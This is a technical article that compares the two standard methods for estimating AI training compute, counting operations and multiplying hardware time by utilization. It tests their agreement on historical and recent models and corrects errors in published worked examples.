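# Estimating AI training compute: how closely Epoch's two methods agree

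## What training compute is and where the two estimates come from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare the size of training efforts. The perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, took about 7 × 10⁵ operations. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10²⁵, according to *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*.

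The training compute figures for GPT-4 and many other large models are outside estimates. Outsiders mostly either count the operations that the model's design and training data require, or multiply how long the chips ran by how fast they worked. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, tried both methods on a few models and got answers that differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, publishes their report and still uses both methods. The agreement matters because outsiders usually have no other way to check their estimates.

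### The quantity and its units

A neural network consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats a cycle of two passes, both defined in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. In the forward pass, the system runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An epoch is one run through the entire training set, so with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 cycles.

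Both passes consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers together, so almost all their arithmetic is multiplication and addition. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre advises that estimators can leave out the other operations, since they make up a very small fraction of the computation. One addition or one multiplication is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating-point is a format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part).

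Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, so some authors and some software count the pair as one operation. Sevilla and colleagues count it as two because they believe NVIDIA does the same in its data sheets. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of 2, which is larger than the factor of 1.7 disagreement in the 2022 comparison.

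FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast it is done. Older papers often give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does by running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds), which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 10²⁰. The NVIDIA H100, a chip that many developers use for training, has a top speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so one H100 can do at most about one petaflop/s-day of work per day at that precision. The estimate for GPT-4 converts to about 350,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 950 years of work for one H100 at top speed.

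An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the chip finishes the 16-bit operation sooner. OpenAI counted this way in 2018, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, uses the same rule.

Sevilla and colleagues count the operations used to train the final version of a model. These include pre-training, the long first phase on a large dataset, and later fine-tuning on a smaller one. The researchers leave out the trial runs in which developers test different designs, partly because papers seldom report the compute those runs used. They also argue that someone who wants to reproduce a model mainly needs to know how much compute the final design took. *Please Report Your Compute* mainly recommends counting the same operations, but concedes that including the experiments would be more rigorous. A training compute figure is therefore smaller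 than the total compute used to develop a model, by an amount that outsiders rarely know.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

Developers often do not report how much compute they used to train a model, so others have to estimate it. *Please Report Your Compute* looked at the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences, ICLR 2021, AAAI-21 and NeurIPS 2021, and found none that stated its compute explicitly and unambiguously. NeurIPS encourages authors to report compute, but typically asks only for the hardware and the training set-up, so readers have to guess how much of the chips' capacity was used. Sevilla and colleagues also found that papers fail to name the chip "in more cases than one might expect".

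Those were mostly oversights or matters of habit. The largest developers have since disclosed less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists compute among the major gaps. Both of Epoch's methods are affected, because counting operations requires the parameter count and dataset size, and the hardware method requires the training duration. When neither method can be used, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, which gives a much rougher estimate.

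### The failure of profilers

Measuring training compute would be better than estimating it, and programs called profilers are designed to record quantities such as a model's running time and operations. Sevilla and colleagues tried profilers from NVIDIA and from PyTorch, a popular software library for building neural networks, but found none that met their needs for training. Tools that counted only the forward pass worked, but problems arose with the backward pass. Many profilers focus on inference, the running of a finished model, which has no backward pass.

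Marius Hobbhahn, one of the six authors, ran the tests behind this verdict, using 13 standard image-recognition networks and one type of NVIDIA chip, the Tesla P100. Four tools gave nearly the same count for a forward pass, but none covered the backward pass. A fifth method, built on NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, covered both, but its counts were visibly wrong. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as a single image, but for some networks the counts did not scale that way. Hobbhahn checked the record operation by operation and found some entries with a count of zero and others that the tool had counted more than once. In the forward pass of one network, VGG13, it had counted a single operation 16 times.

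Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates by hand but could not restore the missing entries. In the cleaned data, the backward pass still took about twice as much compute as the forward pass, the ratio that operation counting assumes. He said that he had no earlier experience with this kind of measurement and might have made "rookie mistakes". When a reader later asked for an update, he replied that he had not tested the tools again.

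The software has improved since then. In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a PyTorch developer explains that the old counters failed because they worked from a simplified description of the model, such as a list of its components, and so missed part of what the software did. The developer's counter intercepts each operation as PyTorch executes it, including those in the backward pass. PyTorch now ships a counter that works this way.

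Mirończuk (2025), in *Different ways of counting PyTorch model FLOPs (library compilation)*, used one tool to measure 86.0 billion FLOP for a forward and backward pass of an image-recognition network. Another tool measured 28.8 billion for the forward pass alone, and three times that is 86.3 billion. Some tools gave different results. One reported 43 billion multiply-add pairs where most of the others found about 14 billion, and another counted each pair as one FLOP instead of two.

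The new counter changes rather little for an outsider. The documentation, PyTorch's *torch.utils* (2023), describes the result as a theoretical count based on the shapes of the arrays, and warns against reading it as a measurement of the hardware. If the counter has no formula for an operation and cannot break it down into operations it has formulas for, it counts that operation as zero. In effect the counter automates operation counting, so it offers no independent third check. It also requires running the model, which an outsider cannot do if the code is secret. Sevilla and colleagues had cited this limitation, along with the bugs, as a reason for their two methods, which had to work on already published models using whatever data the developers had released.

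### Two formulas and their origin

Each method fits on one line.

**Operation counting:** training compute ≈ FLOP in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

**Hardware-time estimate:** training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

In operation counting, the 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula simplifies to about 6 × parameters × tokens. In the hardware-time estimate, peak FLOP/s is the highest speed on the chip's data sheet for the number format in use, and utilization is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. Names for the two methods vary. Sevilla and colleagues write of "counting operations in the model" and "GPU time" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind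 of training chip), while the Joint Research Centre calls them "parameter-based" and "hardware-based". As written, the two formulas share no inputs, which makes their results worth comparing.

Both methods appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of how fast the largest training runs were growing. OpenAI tracked compute because it is easier to quantify than the other two drivers of progress it named, data and better algorithms. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold.

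A short appendix explains where the data points came from. For most papers, OpenAI had enough detail to count the operations directly. For the rest, which it called a significant minority, it estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming a utilization of one third. Wherever it could, it computed both figures "as a consistency check", and in most cases it also confirmed the result with the paper's authors.

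OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and warned that the hardware-time estimate "can easily be off by a factor of 2 or occasionally more". It published both estimates for a handful of models and noted that the two methods often agree quite well. Estimates this rough were good enough to show the trend, since an error of a factor of 3 in one data point hardly changes a trend line that rises 300,000-fold. When OpenAI later extended the analysis back to 1959, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude on the older systems, because many of the old papers left out details of the computers used.

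By its own account, the 2022 report is largely based on this appendix. Sevilla and colleagues added a procedure that others could follow. For operation counting, they tabulated the parameters and forward-pass FLOP of common types of network layer, and argued for the 2-to-1 ratio between the backward and forward passes. For the hardware-time estimate, they explained which facts to look for in a paper, how to read a data sheet, what utilization to assume, and what chip speed to use when a paper doesn't name the hardware. The online version includes calculators for both methods.

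### What the 2022 report claimed

The report's evidence that the methods agree is in one short appendix. Sevilla and colleagues computed both estimates "for a few models for which this is feasible" and found them generally very similar, differing by at most a factor of 1.7. In a footnote to the conclusion, they write more loosely that the estimates "tend to be within a factor of 2 of each other".

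The factor of 1.7 is the largest gap in one small set of models. If one method gives 10²⁴ FLOP for a model in that set, the other gives between about 5.9 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁴. The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb for how closely the methods usually agree, so there can be exceptions. Neither is a guaranteed margin of error. The set was limited to models whose developers had released enough information for both calculations, which many papers do not include.

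Sevilla and colleagues also did not compare either method with a known total. When they announced the report on an online forum, one reader suggested checking the estimates against the exact compute of a model with public code, such as GPT-J. They replied that they had thought of this too, but that it had proved "surprisingly hard" because the profilers were "surprisingly buggy". The factor of 1.7 is therefore the difference between the two estimates, and either one could differ from the true total by more or less than that.

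The paper recommends operation counting whenever the information allows it. It is the more exact method, since the other depends on utilization, which is hard to estimate from outside. The paper suggests that, ideally, one would make both estimates and compare them as a sanity check. Epoch AI still prefers operation counting for its database, for the same reason.

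## How to make each estimate, step by step

### Counting the operations

In a fully connected layer, the simplest part of a neural network, each of N input numbers connects to each of M outputs, and each of the N × M connections has its own parameter, called a weight. To calculate an output, the chip multiplies each input by the weight of its connection to that output and adds up the products. That takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, so the layer needs about 2 × N × M FLOP per token.

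The backward pass makes two calculations at each layer. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error. The other does the same for each input, and the software passes the result back to the layer before. Each calculation runs over the same connections as the forward pass and takes about as many operations, so the backward pass needs about 4 FLOP per connection. Forward and backward together need 6, and if every token uses every parameter once:

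training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes repeats. A model with 10 billion parameters that makes two passes through a dataset of 100 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The calculation doesn't include the number of chips. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on modelling single cells, points out that using more GPUs can change the training time but not the number of operations.

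The 2:1 ratio between the backward and forward passes is approximate. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass anything back to, so its ratio is 1:1. With very small batches, adjusting the weights adds noticeably to the work. Epoch AI gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, with deep convolutional networks trained in large batches almost always close to 2:1. Sevilla and colleagues multiply the forward pass by 3 in their main formula but by 3.5 in their appendix on recurrent networks, which gives a result 17% higher. They also checked dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It hardly changes the count, because the usual software multiplies the switched-off values by zero instead of skipping them.

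### When 6 × parameters × tokens is wrong

The shortcut fails when a token uses some parameters more than once, or not at all.

Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, reuse their weights by sliding a small block of them, called a filter, across the image. A 5 × 5 × 5 filter has 125 weights, but applying it at 40,000 positions creates 5 million connections. For these networks, the estimator has to count connections instead of parameters.

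Embeddings cause the opposite error. An embedding is a table with a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the chip only looks up the right row, which takes no arithmetic. Counting the table at 6 FLOP per parameter therefore overstates the compute of a small model with a large vocabulary. In large models the table is a minimal share of the total, according to *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024). Some models reuse the table as their final layer, where they do multiply by it, so in those models it should be counted once.

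Long contexts add operations that involve no parameters. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers compare each token with the others in its context. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives the forward pass of one transformer layer as 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h FLOP, where B is the number of sequences in a batch, s is their length in tokens and h is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). The first term is the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The second is the comparison between tokens, and it equals s/(6h) times the first. At a width of 8,192, a context of 4,096 tokens adds about 8%, which an estimator can ignore. A context of 131,072 tokens adds about 270%, so the shortcut would miss most of the compute.

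Narayanan and colleagues then multiply the forward pass's compute by 4, not 3, because their software repeats the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. The standard formula doesn't count such repeats.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, called "experts", so the estimate counts only the parameters each token uses, known as active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion are active, each token needs about 6 × 40 billion FLOP in training. Using all 600 billion would make the estimate 15 times too large.

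### Multiplying hardware time by speed

The hardware-time estimate starts with chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. In an example from Epoch AI, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. Some papers report chip-time directly.

The next step is to identify the type of chip. If the paper doesn't name it, the developer and the year may be enough to infer it. Google, for example, mostly trains on its own chips, called TPUs. If the chip still can't be identified, Sevilla and colleagues suggest using the average speed of the chips in that year's papers. They calculated these averages from 35 publications. For 2017, the average was 5.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32, the standard 32-bit number format.

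The third thing to establish is the number format, which can change the estimate several-fold. NVIDIA (2019) lists the data-centre version of its V100 chip at 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32 and about 8 times that, 125 × 10¹², on its tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming FP32 for work before 2019 and the fastest format for big models from companies, which have the engineers to make it work and can save a lot of money by using it. The format is harder to guess for academic work. Most of the few PhD students they asked did not try to optimise their runs. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used the tensor cores, which leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of 4.

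Once the chip and format are settled, the estimator can look up the peak FLOP/s. The data sheet for the A100, the V100's successor, also lists higher figures that assume sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers are zero. Sevilla and colleagues consider these figures relevant only to running a finished model.

The last input is utilization. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because few workloads divide evenly among all of a chip's circuits. Sevilla and colleagues recommend 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, though they are uncertain which rate is best.

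Their evidence for language models mixes measurements and judgement. Narayanan and colleagues reached 43% to 52% on large clusters while trying to maximise utilisation. Google reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model, and up to 62% with the same software elsewhere. Researchers at Google estimated 25% for GPT-3. An EleutherAI researcher thought 40% was achievable on A100s, and a draft report on AI timelines gave subjective guesses of 25% for large projects that try to optimise and 10% for those that don't try hard. The default of 30% is therefore near the bottom of what well-funded developers had reported. If a run reached 60%, the default would give half the true compute.

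Less evidence supports the 40% default. Hobbhahn measured utilization between 30% and 75% for most of the image networks in his profiler tests, all on a single chip. Two networks measured below 4%, which he attributed to miscounting by the profiler.

Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization for large training runs that use many chips. When a developer doesn't report its utilization, Epoch looks at comparable models from about the same time. Small academic runs can fall well below that range. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed training steps for the Pythia language models on the kinds of GPU that universities own. With default settings, training would take 6 times as long as the data sheets imply, a utilization of about 17%. Better settings made training 4.3 times faster on average. An assumed utilization is therefore partly a guess about how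 much effort the developer put into tuning.

### The 2017 Transformer, both ways

The original Transformer, a translation model, is one of the few models whose developers published enough detail to use both methods. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the larger of two versions trained for 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 chips, which took 3.5 days. Each batch had about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 of translation. This version has 213 million parameters and a width of 1,024. It has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. One encoder layer and one decoder layer together contain three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks (pairs of fully connected layers).

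Sevilla and colleagues use this model to demonstrate operation counting, and arrive at 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. There is a mistake in the attention blocks. Each block has 16 parts, called heads, and the calculation enters 64 as the width of the input to each head. But 64 is the width of what a head produces. According to Vaswani and colleagues, each head takes in the full 1,024 numbers. The correction more than triples the cost of attention:

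| FLOP in a forward pass, per pair of source and target tokens | Input width 64 (published) | Input width 1,024 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| One attention block | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁶ |
| One feed-forward block | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| All six encoder and six decoder layers | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| Final layer | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| Whole forward pass | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| **Training: × 3 × 25,000 × 300,000** | **6.97 × 10¹⁸** | **9.3 × 10¹⁸** |

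The shortcut gives nearly the same answer: 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion tokens is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The token count is 25,000 tokens per batch × 300,000 batches. Each batch has 50,000 tokens in total, but counting all of them would wrongly double the result. Source tokens go through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, so each token uses only about half the model.

The other inputs have little effect on the estimate. The calculation assumes sentences of 20 tokens, but even at 100 tokens an attention block would need only 4% more compute. It also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000. The English–German model had about 37,000, and using that figure raises the total to 9.7 × 10¹⁸.

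Checking the parameter count could have revealed the mistake. With the right width, the layers have 176 million parameters. The model uses one table of about 38 million parameters for both the embeddings and the final layer, which brings the total to 214 million, almost exactly what the paper reports. Epoch AI's current documentation repeats the count with 64 and runs the same check. It gets about 213 million, but only because it counts the shared table three times, which happens to make up for the parameters missing from the attention blocks.

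For the hardware-time estimate, eight chips running for 3.5 days is 28 chip-days, or 2.4 million chip-seconds. Vaswani and colleagues estimate the P100's sustained speed at 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the training compute reported in their paper. Their speed is close to the chip's peak, so this figure includes almost no discount for utilization. At 30% utilization the estimate is 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at 40% it is 9.2 × 10¹⁸.

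The 40% default suits a model this small, trained on one machine, better than the 30% default for large language models does. At 40%, the two methods agree to within about 2%. But the mistaken count agrees just as well with the estimate at 30%, so someone free to choose the rate would have found support for either count.

### A count that is 700 times too large

The other worked example by Sevilla and colleagues has a much bigger error. It uses an invented network that processes sequences of 20 images, each 400 × 400 pixels with 5 channels (numbers per pixel). A convolutional layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5 to each image, moving them two pixels at a time. Its output goes to an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one image to the next, and then to a very small final layer.

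The convolutional layer produces 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers per image. Each is computed from 125 inputs and takes 250 FLOP, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP. The formula in the same report's table of layers, 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S², gives the same result. Here K is the filter's side length, C is the number of channels, H and W are the image's height and width, D is the number of filters and S is the step size. The worked example, however, uses H² × W² in place of K² × H × W and gets 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP. This is 6,400 times too high, equivalent to 1.6 million FLOP per output number instead of 250.

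The error also changes which layer matters. The LSTM takes 1.31 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. Sevilla and colleagues drop it from the total as negligible next to the convolution, when it actually does about 90% of the work. Training covers 10 epochs of 100 batches of 128 sequences, or 2.56 million images:

- published: 1.024 × 10¹² × 3 × 2.56 million = 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- corrected: (1.6 × 10⁸ + 1.31 × 10⁹) × 3 × 2.56 million = 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

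The published total is about 700 times too large. For a real network, a rough hardware-time estimate would have exposed the error. One V100 running at 40% of its FP32 peak would need about half an hour for the corrected total and two weeks for the published one. Epoch AI's current table of layers gives the H² × W² version as the general formula, so anyone who applies it to an image network will repeat the mistake.

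### A hardware estimate that depends on the number format

Image GPT is a transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict images pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that the version called iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days", but not in which number format. Sevilla and colleagues assumed 16-bit tensor cores, since this was a large and recent model from a company, and took 30% utilization:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

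In FP32 the same calculation gives 1.0 × 10²¹, an eighth as much.

We can test the assumption by counting the operations. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues) reports that iGPT-L has 1,362 million parameters and a width of 1,536, and that it trained for a million steps on batches of 128 images. (The paper also says "1.4M parameters", evidently a misprint for 1.4 billion.) Each pixel is one token. OpenAI trained the model at two resolutions, 32 × 32 and 48 × 48, and does not say which took the 2,500 days.

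| | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 1,024 | 2,304 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| With attention between tokens added | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Utilization this implies in FP32 | 35% | 89% |
| Utilization this implies on tensor cores | 4% | 11% |

If the figure of 2,500 days is for the smaller images, FP32 fits well, because it implies an ordinary utilization of 35%, while the tensor cores would imply an extraordinarily poor 4%. If the figure is for the larger images, FP32 is almost ruled out, because it would require a utilization above 75%, which Sevilla and colleagues consider very unlikely even on a single chip. The developers would then have used the tensor cores inefficiently.

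Weak evidence favours the larger images, but it is not enough to settle the format. OpenAI compares the 2,500 days with the training time of MoCo, a "similarly performing" model. The only MoCo result in OpenAI's tables is 68.6% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. iGPT-L's score was closer to MoCo's at the higher resolution (65.2%) than at the lower (60.3%).

The estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ is too high by a factor of nearly 7 for the smaller images and 2.7 for the larger ones. Both factors are larger than the 1.7 in the 2022 comparison. Epoch AI's documentation still uses this estimate as its worked example of the hardware-time method.

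## How closely the two estimates agree, and why

### The published comparisons

In 2018 OpenAI published both estimates for five models. AlexNet and VGG recognise images, Seq2Seq translates text and DeepSpeech2 transcribes speech. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. The table gives the estimates in petaflop/s-days. The last column shows the same division with both estimates recalculated from the inputs that OpenAI printed.

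| Model | Operation count | Hardware-time estimate | Hardware ÷ count | Hardware ÷ count, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 | 1.40 |

The widest published gap is a factor of 1.4, for Neural Architecture Search. But two of the published results don't follow from their inputs. For Seq2Seq, OpenAI lists 652 million words, 7.5 passes through the data and 0.38 billion multiply-add pairs per word. Those inputs give 0.129 petaflop/s-days, but OpenAI reports 0.085. With the corrected figure, the gap for Seq2Seq is also a factor of 1.4. VGG's hardware-time estimate should be 0.10 petaflop/s-days, which is almost the same as the estimate from counting operations.

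DeepSpeech2 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because OpenAI assumed 50% utilization for it and 33% for the other four models. At 33%, the hardware-time estimate would drop to 0.16 and the gap would grow to about 1.9. OpenAI doesn't explain the 50%, but it may have had a good reason, since it used other rates when it had more specific information, for example from a paper's authors.

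The 2022 check by Sevilla and colleagues, which found a maximum gap of 1.7, is harder to examine because the text doesn't name the models and leaves the details to a chart and a linked spreadsheet. A newer study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), plotted both estimates for models in Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. It found the two estimates comparable, but the text doesn't state the largest gap. Heim and Sevilla are authors of both reports.

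### Why the estimates agree

Suppose that the chip, the training time, the number format and the operation count are all correct. Chips × time × peak FLOP/s is the most work the hardware could have done. The count divided by that maximum is the run's actual utilization, and the hardware-time estimate is the same maximum times the assumed utilization. Therefore:

hardware-time estimate ÷ operation count = assumed utilization ÷ actual utilization

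If the estimate assumes 30% utilization, as is usual for language models, a gap under a factor of 1.7 means that actual utilization was between about 18% and 51%. With the 40% default for other networks, the range is 24% to 68%. The two methods agree because most developers' utilization falls in a fairly narrow range and the defaults are near the middle of it. OpenAI's inputs imply utilization of 24% for Neural Architecture Search, 32% for AlexNet and VGG, 46% for Seq2Seq and 61% for DeepSpeech2.

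Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Within that range, a 30% default is off by at most a factor of 2, which matches the rule of thumb in the 2022 report.

An estimate that assumes 30% utilization can be too low by a factor of 3.3 at most, because utilization can't exceed 100%. But it can be too high by any factor, because a run can use any smaller share of its chips' capacity, such as 5% or 1%.

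### Utilization figures that already contain the count

An outsider might expect to do better with a utilization rate that the developer reports. That usually makes the hardware-time estimate more accurate, but it stops being a check on the count. The figure that developers usually report is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, define it as:

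MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

The FLOP per token used to calculate a reported MFU comes from an operation count, about 6 × parameters plus a term for attention. If an outsider multiplies chips × time × peak FLOP/s by this MFU, the peak cancels out and leaves tokens × FLOP per token, which is the same operation count. The two estimates therefore have to agree, even if the count is wrong. A reported MFU is still useful when the developer withholds the number of parameters or tokens, because an outsider can use it to recover the developer's own count.

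Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, estimated that pre-training an Italian company's language model took 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. They multiplied 235,000 hours on A100 chips by a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an observed MFU of 21%. Counting operations from the report's rounded figures of 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Rounding explains part of the difference, since the report also gives the active share as 20.27% of 16 billion parameters, or 3.2 billion.

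The circular reasoning can also start from the operation count. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) counted 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. From that count, they derived 1.26 million H100 hours by assuming 38% utilization. Using those hours in a hardware-time estimate, again at 38%, would give back exactly the original count.

A utilization figure can test the operation count only if it is assumed or was measured without using that count. Power consumption might one day provide such a measurement. Enskat and Wiesner timed almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and found that power rose roughly in line with MFU on each type. The average error was between 3.5% and 14%. But each type needed its own calibration, which relied on operation counts, and every run used a single chip.

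### Other meanings of utilization

Hardware FLOP utilization includes every operation the chips execute, while MFU includes only those the model requires. The two differ when software repeats the forward pass, as Narayanan and colleagues' software did. With a full repeat, MFU is three quarters of hardware utilization, so their hardware utilization of 43% to 52% corresponds to an MFU of about 32% to 39%, much closer to the default of 30%.

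Monitoring software also reports a "GPU utilization", which is only the share of time the chip is doing anything. When Enskat and Wiesner trained on one example at a time, MFU was around 1%, while NVIDIA's tool showed 40% to 55% utilization. On an AMD chip, the reported utilization was 100% at every batch size. Using this figure in the formula instead of MFU could make an estimate dozens of times too large.

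Even a real MFU can produce a wrong estimate if the developer calculated it with a different peak from the one the estimator uses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 449 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and an "achievable" MFU of 57%. Those figures imply a peak of about 790 × 10¹² FLOP/s, well below the 989 × 10¹² that *It's All Training* (2026) gives for the closely related H100. Multiplying the higher peak by 57% would make the estimate about 1.8 times the count.

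Low-precision training causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues report that the FP8 peak is typically twice the 16-bit peak, and they cite DeepSeek's V3 model as a sign that FP8 training is promising. At the same assumed utilization, using the FP8 peak instead of the 16-bit peak doubles the hardware-time estimate. The benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always calculates utilization by dividing by the BF16 peak, so its utilization figures have to be multiplied by the BF16 peak, even for a run in FP8.

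### Tests on recent models

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10²⁵ when they include attention over long texts. Wani and colleagues cite a reported MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1. By the ratio above, a hardware-time estimate that assumes 30% MFU would be 1.3 to 1.4 times too low, which is within the 2022 range. Interruptions matter little here, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilization during Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

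Three mixture-of-experts models from 2026 are a harder test. All three are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters:

- **Beam**, from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides every input. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips, but for 1.7 of those days the cluster did other work.
- **Trinity Large**, from Arcee AI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the parameters, the tokens and the 2,048 B300 chips. Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that pre-training took 33 days.
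- **EngGPT2**, with the inputs above.

The table also includes some dense models. Wani and colleagues list the chip-hours for two Llama models, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists them for two small research models. All the hardware-time estimates assume 30% utilization and peak 16-bit throughput of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the GB300 and B300 (Reflection's figure), 989 × 10¹² for the H100 and GH200, and 312 × 10¹² for the A100.

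| Model | Parameters per token | Tokens | Chip-hours | Count (FLOP) | Hardware-time estimate (FLOP) | Hardware ÷ count | Utilization implied by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 23.4 of 501.3 billion | 23.8 trillion | 2.98 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 14% |
| Trinity Large | 13 of 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.62 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 10% |
| EngGPT2 | 3 of 16 billion | 2.5 trillion | 235,000 | 4.5 × 10²² | 7.9 × 10²² | 1.8 | 17% |
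| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15.6 trillion | 1.46 million | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 15.6 trillion | 7.0 million | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 | 26% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.94 | 32% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger | 3 billion | 500 billion | 6,300 | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 0.75 | 40% |
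| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, smaller | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 790 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.83 | 36% |

For all three mixture-of-experts models the gap is wider than 1.7, although EngGPT2's falls to 1.6 with 3.2 billion active parameters. Each hardware-time estimate is too high because the default utilization is higher than what the developers achieved. New, unreliable chips may partly explain the low utilization, since Sirovatka and colleagues describe recurrent faults on their brand-new B300s. But EngGPT2 ran on much older A100s, and its MFU was also only 21%. That suggests that the sparse design itself lowers utilization, because the chips have to send tokens back and forth to whichever chips hold the right experts.

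The two estimates agree within a factor of 1.4 for four of the five dense models in the table. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose listed GPU-hours far exceed the 0.55 million that Wani and colleagues' own formula would give at 38% utilization. The listed hours may therefore include work beyond the run that the operation count covers.

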